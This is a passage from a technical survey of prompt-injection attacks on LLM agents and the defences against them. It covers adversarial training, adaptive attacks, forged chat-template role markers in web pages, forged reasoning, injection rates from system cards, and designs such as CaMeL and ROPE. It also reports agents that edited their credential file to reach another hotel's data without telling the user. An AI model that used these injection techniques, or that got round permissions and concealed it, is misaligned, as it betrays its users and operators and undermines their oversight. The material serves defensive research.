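Doubling Nemotron's SecAlign++ training cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 4.0 to 0.7 percent, but Nemotron's score on a Python programming test fell from 64.6 to 13.4 percent. RAISED left that score close to the original, but it also preserves the original model's mistakes. If the frozen copy chooses the wrong tool for a task, the student learns to choose it too.

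### Attackers who adapt to the training

All the attacks in the table were fixed texts written without reference to the defended model. Nasr and colleagues tested earlier training methods against attackers who could revise their text after each response. Their attack succeeded against StruQ in every case they tried. Meta SecAlign, a model from the same line of work as SecAlign++, followed 2 percent of AgentDojo's fixed attacks and 96 percent of the adapted ones. The successful texts often imitated a system message, which suggests the models had not learned to rely on the marked parts of the prompt.

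Nasr and colleagues compare this with image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed. Only training that kept searching for new attacks produced real robustness, and only against the kinds of attack included in the search. RAISED writes all its injections before the student starts training, so it does not meet this condition.

Dhouib and colleagues tried an adaptive attack program, PISmith, on their models. For most combinations of model and defence, it never found an attack that worked even partly, so it had nothing to improve on. They do not count this as evidence of robustness, because a better search might still find attacks that work. How well RAISED resists adaptive attackers is therefore unknown.

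### Keeping role markers out of outside text

A model that ranks instructions by source needs the source of each piece of text. The agent's software stores the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user, assistant or tool. A chat template joins the messages into one sequence, with a marker before each one that names its role and another marker after it. The tokenizer usually turns each marker into a reserved token, which ordinary text should never produce. The format is deterministic, so a short program could assign the correct role to every token.

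This works only if outside text cannot produce a reserved token. Suppose a web page contains the text of the marker that closes a tool's output, then the text of the marker that opens a user's turn, then a command. If the software pastes the page into the conversation and tokenizes everything as one string, the tokenizer may convert those markers into reserved tokens. The tool's output then ends early, and the command is formatted as a user's turn. In SQL injection, a visitor's input similarly closes its string and adds new structure to a query.

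The software should therefore tokenize outside text separately, with recognition of reserved tokens switched off, and then join the lists of tokens. The marker then becomes several ordinary tokens that spell the same text, so a page about chat templates stays readable. Escaping a quotation mark in SQL likewise keeps the character but removes its structural meaning. Deleting the marker is less safe, because the text on either side can join to form a new marker. With a hosted model, the vendor normally controls this step. Anyone who runs an open model can check it by putting a marker's text in a harmless document and searching the resulting tokens for the reserved one.

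Correct encoding protects the format, but it gives a weaker guarantee than escaping. A database's grammar ensures that a correctly escaped string is data, but no grammar forces a language model to treat a tool's output as data, even when every marker is in the right place. An attacker may not need a marker at all, just as the attacker in Su and Wassermann's shop example changed the query through the card type without a quotation mark.

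### The role assigned and the role perceived

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured which role a model represents a piece of text as having. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for five roles, including the model's own reasoning, which many models write before they answer. They then trained linear probes to predict the role from the model's activations. Because the wording was the same for every role, the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. "Userness" is the probability that a probe assigns to the user role.

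They then applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening, changing only the markers:

| Markers | Average probability that the probe gave to "reasoning" for the model's reasoning text |
|---|---|
| correct | 85% |
| none | 83% |
| everything marked as the user's | 85% |

The style of the reasoning text was enough to produce the representation that the probes had learned from the markers, even when the marker was wrong. The same happened with text in the style of a user, which kept an average Userness of 76 to 88 percent across 200 real conversations and four models even when Ye and colleagues marked it as tool output.

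To test whether this affects attacks, they gave an agent a web page to summarize and hid a command in it to send a file of secrets to an outside server. They wrapped the same command in 212 different templates. Some claimed that the text came from the user, and others used fake chat headers in the formats of other models. In 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 percent of the time when the command's Userness was lowest and 70 percent when it was highest. Templates claiming that the text came from the user made up 24 percent of all templates but all of the top 5 percent by Userness.

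The rise from 2 to 70 percent is an association, and a template can also make a command more persuasive for reasons unrelated to roles. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that Userness still predicted success among templates that claimed the same role. Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence that style matters. When they added forged reasoning in the model's own style to harmful requests, the model complied 61 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent after another model rewrote the same arguments in a plainer style. Absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, which suggests that the model did not evaluate them as it would someone else's arguments. Gupta and Tembey's comparison is consistent with this, since its role probe also did better on attacks that succeeded.

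Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mostly by memorizing familiar attacks and that the boundaries between roles do not exist in the models' internal representations. Their evidence for the second conclusion comes from four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it may not apply to the largest ones. Training can change how strongly an injection affects a model internally. Dhouib and colleagues compared activations on 88 pairs of clean and injected texts. At the layer where the injection had the most effect, it changed the original Gemma's activations by 45 percent in relative terms and the RAISED version's by 23 percent. They did not measure roles, so the smaller change could mean that the trained model better distinguishes who wrote the text or that it recognizes a familiar kind of attack. Running Ye and colleagues' probes on a model before and after such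 training would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Recognizing an injection and following it

A model can also identify an injection correctly and still fail to resist it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, trained probes on activations to detect whether an agent's latest tool output contained an injection. They then examined 634 turns in which it did and the probe had flagged it. The model was Qwen3-8B, which writes out its reasoning, and another language model, GPT-5.4, classified the reasoning and action in each turn:

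| What happened in the turn | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The reasoning did not consider the risk | 196 | 30.9% |
| The reasoning recognized the risk, but the model did not defend itself successfully | 298 | 47.0% |
| The reasoning rejected the injection, and the action did not advance it | 140 | 22.1% |

The 47.0 percent includes turns in which the model only prepared for the injected task or otherwise failed to respond safely, as well as turns in which it carried out the task, so the share of completed attacks is smaller. GPT-5.4 judged each turn without access to the rest of the run. Dong and colleagues also chose the settings in which attacks succeeded most often, and Qwen3-8B was the most vulnerable of their eight models. Over all their settings, 24.1 percent of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 0.4 percent for GLM-5.2, a much larger model. The 47.0 percent therefore shows that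 a model can recognize an injection and still not refuse it, but not how often this happens in a leading model.

Dong and colleagues also trained new probes on the base versions of two Qwen models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. The probes distinguished clean from injected tool outputs with AUROCs of 0.964 and 0.945. Since the base models already represented this difference, safety training may need to teach models to act on it more than to detect it.

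Dong and colleagues tested this idea without retraining. When the probe flagged a tool output, their software started the model's reasoning with a short statement that the content was untrusted and that the model must not carry out tasks from it. On the hardest settings, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47.2 to 2.9 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6 percent to zero for Qwen3.5-27B. Inserting the statement at every turn stopped about as many attacks, but the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks.

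Some attacks still worked. In one run, the user asked for a French restaurant in Paris that opens on Sundays. The model began its reasoning with the inserted warning and chose a suitable restaurant, but then followed the injected instruction to email an outside address. Dong and colleagues did not test attackers who optimize directly against the probe or the inserted warning.

### Injection rates published in 2026

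Developers report injection rates in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. These rates depend heavily on the task, the number of attempts and whether the attacker can adapt.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test, a competition run for the security company Gray Swan. In it, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. They could read the agent's response and revise their attack. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply did not reveal it. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants knew the target action and the conversation so far, which real attackers often would not. Successes grew in proportion to attempts, so there was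 no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked. The test is not fully independent, because employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper and some of the developers sponsored the competition.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for resistance to prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that an attacker succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0 percent of cases, compared with 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.8 against an adaptive attack tool, and an earlier VentureBeat article covers Opus 4.6. The table combines these results, with "Unclear" where the figures do not show whether the attacker revised the text between attempts.

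| Model | Test | Did the attacks adapt? | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | public competition | yes | 0.5% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | public competition | yes | 8.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | operating a screen, no safeguards | unclear | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | coding, no safeguards | yes | 7.03% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | unclear | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
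| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | unclear | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | unclear | – | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | unclear | – | 20.0% within 15 |

The two rows for Opus 4.8 differ by a factor of 14 on a single attempt. Safeguards outside the model reduced the coding figure to 2.09 percent, so an operator should check whether a published rate was measured with them. The comparison with Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a competitor's system card and dates from July 2026, so it omits newer models such as Opus 5.5.

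If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 17.8 percent chance per attempt would be practically certain to succeed within 200 attempts. The measured rate was 78.6 percent, probably because attacks almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. An attacker who can try only once per victim can still reach many victims. If 100,000 agents each read one message as effective as those in the benchmark, about 200 would follow it at a success rate of 0.2 percent.

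Browser agents show the largest improvement. VentureBeat puts the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 at about 31 percent before safeguards, in tests by professional attackers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software succeeded in 129 scenarios, though this result does not rule out a true rate of about 2 percent. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

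Current models resist attacks that do not adapt much more easily than those that do, as Nakibly and Babo's replay of attacks from GitHub showed. Training has therefore probably taught models to resist much of the crude injection text that agents encounter, but an attacker who can test against the same model may still succeed.

### Judging errors inside one reader

A model that enforces the rule itself judges the same tokens it acts on, so there is no separate filter to read the text differently. If a person approves the text beforehand, that person may see something different from what the model reads, so the operator still has to clean up invisible characters and hidden markup.

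The failures in the studies by Nasr, Ye, Dong and their colleagues are errors of judgment. The model received the injected text and any role markers intact, but it treated the text as coming from someone with authority, overlooked the risk, or noted the risk and acted anyway. Role confusion resembles a parser differential, since the template assigns the text one role and the model represents it as having another. But rewriting the input into a standard form cannot remove this mismatch, because the template is already unambiguous. The model has to learn to give the markers more weight than the style of the text.

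Correcting such an error takes longer than updating a detector. The developer has to retrain the model and check that it still completes ordinary tasks, and an operator who uses the model through a vendor's service has to wait for the new version. Until then, the error directly affects the next tool call, because the same model judges the text and chooses the call.

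## Limiting what a language model can do with untrusted text

If a model obeys a payment instruction hidden in an email, the user loses no money until the agent's software runs the payment tool. That software is an ordinary program and can apply fixed rules. An operator who assumes that some injections will get past both the detector and the model's training can use such rules to limit what the model can do when one succeeds.

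### The tool call as the sink

In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent of the parameterized query. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. Detectors, defensive training and markers around outside text are attempts to add that separation. He therefore thinks prompt injection will probably never be fixed as thoroughly as parameterized queries fixed SQL injection.

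He compares the model to a confused deputy, a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable". He advises constraining the system's actions with safeguards that do not use a language model. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion that a model should have only the privileges of the person whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an agent could not use the payment tool while reading email from strangers.

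His argument about the single channel applies to the prompt, but a tool call is structured. A program can parse the tool's name and named arguments and check them before the call runs. The tool call can therefore serve as the sink, even though the model has no grammar.

The rule for this sink is harder to write than a placeholder. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a code repository and then to summarize it. The first task needs write permission and the second does not, so the right rule depends on the request. The tool's actions also have to be specific enough to write rules about. If an agent operates a browser through clicks and keystrokes, it is hard to write a rule about clicks that means "comment on this issue only". One system they discuss, ceLLMate, applies its rules to the HTTP requests that the clicks produce.

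The following example helps to compare several designs that researchers have proposed for such rules. A user asks an assistant to pay a plumber's bill that arrived by email. An attacker has sent a similar email with a different account number. The payment tool takes an account and an amount.

### Passing numbers and choices instead of text

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting the work between two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the text but cannot call tools, and its results go into variables that the privileged model can pass on without reading. This suits an assistant that summarizes email, because only the user needs to read the summary, but not a task in which the next action depends on the text's content.

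*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model return whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a list the designer wrote in advance, none of which can contain an instruction. The designer also limits the length of any array, because a long enough series of values could encode a message.

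They built three agents this way. In the shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for its relevance. The scheduling agent reduces the other person's emails to a list of fixed time slots. In the bug-fixing agent, the quarantined model reads the bug report and returns a category for the bug and the file and line numbers of suspicious code. A planner that never receives the report writes three repair plans from these values. A judge that has read the report then picks a plan, but can return only its number.

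| Agent | Tasks completed, ordinary design | Tasks completed, typed values | Successful attacks, ordinary design | Successful attacks, typed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The test used only one fixed injection per agent, so the zeros are convincing mainly because the design leaves no route for an instruction. The shopping result is weak evidence about lost usefulness. The researchers had added artificial reviews to an existing benchmark whose tasks ask for products with certain attributes and prices, so an agent could succeed without the reviews' wording. Bug fixing is a better test, and the agent lost a third of its successes on it. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the explanations in bug reports, which numbers and categories cannot convey. They also needed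 considerable testing to find a suitable set of fields, and a designer would have to repeat that work for each new kind of task.

### Fixing the plan before reading the email

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, also separates the two models. It additionally tracks where each value came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes a process with four steps:

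1. The privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model to extract values from outside text.
3. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tags and allows or refuses the call.

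A simplified plan for the plumber's bill would be:

```
email = find_email("plumber's bill")
bill = extract(email, ["account", "amount"])
send_payment(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

The email cannot add a step to this program, such as forwarding the inbox, but it can supply the account number the program needs. The tag on `bill.account` records that the value came from an email, so a policy can block payment to that account.

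Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policy checks. They compared it with Randori, an agent of their own:

| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
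| | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

The fixed plan stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that the plan for the user's task would never contain. Adding the policy checks stopped the rest, but CaMeL completed only about half as many tasks with them on. The percentages are uncertain because there were only 16 tasks. The totals differ because some of the CaMeL runs under attack did not finish. The comparison comes from a paper that also proposes a competitor to CaMeL.

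Randori recovers many of the lost tasks through endorsement, in which the plan declares, before the agent reads anything, that it will accept a particular untrusted value. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited endorsement. The user had asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's developers had recorded a successful attack of the same kind and placed it outside the threats CaMeL addresses. When a user delegates a decision to a document, the document's source does not show whether its instructions are genuine.

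Tasks that require replanning are a greater problem for CaMeL. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's 60 tasks with any of four models, whereas GPT-4o-mini without a defence completed 46.7 percent. CaMeL also has to plan how to parse a tool's output before seeing it. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave out the output format, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed that information for reasonable results, so a comparison that omitted it would understate what CaMeL can do.

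Ma and colleagues' own design, ROPE, restricts only the sensitive arguments and does not fix the plan in advance. Before the task starts, a model reads the trusted request and decides which sources may supply each argument. The sources can be the request itself, a sender the user named, or the user's protected records. Ordinary code then requires each value to appear whole in text from an accepted source, so a source containing `notevil.com` does not permit `evil.com`. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE completed 36.7 percent of the AgentDyn tasks and let 0.3 percent of attacks succeed. It relies on the platform to verify senders correctly.

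In *CapLite* (2026), a planner fixes every tool call that changes something before the agent reads any tool output, but a second model can adapt the lookups during the run. The system derives its policy from verbs in the tools' names and descriptions. It refuses any tool it cannot classify, so an unusual name can make a harmless tool unavailable. Its developers audited 25,452 runs and found no violations of the policy.

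### Leaving the choice out of the tool

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studies a service that keeps many hotels' data in one database. Such a service usually offers a tool like `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)` and checks that the user may see the requested hotel. This is safe when an ordinary program makes the call, because the program's code determines which hotel it asks for. When a language model makes the call, any text in its context can influence which hotel it asks for. If the user manages several hotels, the server's check passes for all of them, so it won't catch a request for the wrong one.

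One design removes `hotel_id` from the tool's arguments. The server reads the permitted hotels from a signed credential, and a lower layer restricts every database query to those hotels. Even if the model fully follows an injected instruction, it has no argument for naming another hotel.

To test this, they gave agents a task at one hotel, for a user entitled to three. They ran 373 trials with eight model configurations and judged the results from the server's log. Some trials included a false system directive and others an instruction inside a guest's note. With the ordinary tool, models complied with the same two texts at very different rates:

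| Model | Obeyed the false directive | Obeyed the guest note |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |

The last two rows cover too few trials to mean much. The two OpenAI rows may differ because of model size as well as generation, since the older model is a small version. A third, ordinary-sounding request was for another hotel's figures, supposedly for a comparison. Claude Opus 5, which had refused every injection, fetched the figures in all 18 trials, while the GPT-5.6 models declined in all 15. Whenever a model requested data from the tool, the tool supplied it.

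Baig and colleagues conclude that the interface has to provide the guarantee. The refusal rate may change when an operator switches model or provider, even if the code stays the same, and running more trials only makes the estimate of that rate more precise. They also point out that no detector can decide whether a request for a comparison is legitimate, because an honest manager might word it identically. This weakens their count of leaks. Treating the comparison as a leak assumes that the task should have been limited to one hotel, but the user was entitled to access all three.

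Without the argument, no call that named another hotel succeeded, but 12 of 56 agents used a command line to edit the file that recorded their permitted hotel and so obtained another hotel's data. Eleven of them ran on Gemini and one on GPT-5.4-mini, and none told the user. In the intended design, a signature protects this information, and the company's live server rejected altered and unsigned credentials. Removing an argument therefore helps only if the agent has no other way to change the value the server uses instead.

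Baig and colleagues measured the design's effect on query speed, but not on the agent's ability to complete tasks. An agent whose session covers one hotel cannot compare it with others, even when the comparison is legitimate. If the credential covers three hotels, the design does not restrict the agent to the one its task concerns. At three hotels, the median database time rose from 65 to 452 milliseconds, mostly because the database lacked a suitable index. At 15 hotels, it exceeded ten seconds. A stricter version inside the database avoided that jump, but the company had not yet installed it on its main server.

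### Where the fake bill stops

In the example, the attacker wants the assistant to pay the wrong account. Baig and colleagues did not test payments, but a tool could apply their idea by accepting only saved payees and doing the account lookup itself.

| Design | Where the attacker's account stops | What the attacker can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| Typed values | between the two models, if the payee is a choice from a saved list | the amount, which is a plain number |
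| CaMeL, checks off | nowhere | the account and the amount |
| CaMeL, checks on | at the payment call, if the policy requires a trusted account | whether the genuine bill gets paid, as the same rule refuses it |
| ROPE | at the payment call, unless the email has the plumber's verified address | the amount, if no rule covers it |
| Tool without an account argument | the model has nowhere to put it | the amount, and which saved payee the model chooses |

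The result for typed values depends on which types the designer chooses. Account numbers are often whole numbers, so a designer who lets the quarantined model return an account number as an integer also lets it return the attacker's.

If the user had asked only for a summary of the inbox, CaMeL's plan would contain no payment step, and the attack would fail even with the checks off. If the restricted payment tool were the only defense, a hijacked model could still pay the real plumber when the user hadn't asked for a payment.

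If a rule blocks the genuine bill, the software can show the user the account number and ask for approval. This helps if the user compares the number with an earlier bill, but a user who checks it against the email will approve the fake bill.

### What still gets through

A free-text answer has no typed sink. An assistant asked for a summary may report that the plumber's bill is overdue and give the attacker's bank account, and the user may then make the payment themselves. Ma and colleagues exclude such harm from what ROPE defends against. *SPILLWAY* (2026) likewise says that no check on a call's target can catch injected text in an answer or in a message to a legitimate recipient. Text that the privileged model never reads can also cause harm later. In Jacob and colleagues' scheduling agent, the other person's description of the meeting goes into the user's calendar, where a different agent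 may read it without the same protection.

An attacker can also alter a permitted value or influence the choice among several permitted values. Ma and colleagues prove that, if the platform's records are correct, a value found only in text an attacker can write will not reach an argument guarded by source. They acknowledge that an injection can still steer the agent towards the wrong accepted value. If the inbox holds two genuine bills, the agent might pay the one the user did not mean. Parameterized queries have the same limit, as the earlier online shop example shows.

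Tracking where values came from can also fail. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the program skips that step, the unchanged variable may reveal just as much about the secret, but CaMeL doesn't mark it. They avoid this in their own system by proving properties of the interpreter, but the proof depends on the tools' developers labeling every source correctly.

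A policy check that parses a command differently from the program that runs it reintroduces the parser differential. Baig and colleagues found a related mismatch in their own code during development. The code accepted digits from other scripts when reading hotel numbers from a credential, so group names that looked different to an administrator could refer to the same hotel. They now accept only the digits 0 to 9, without leading zeros. In its tests, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) puts each call's arguments into a standard form before judging the call. The risk is small for a tool that takes a number or a choice from a list. It is much larger for one that accepts whole commands, because the check then has to interpret a language as rich as the command line's.
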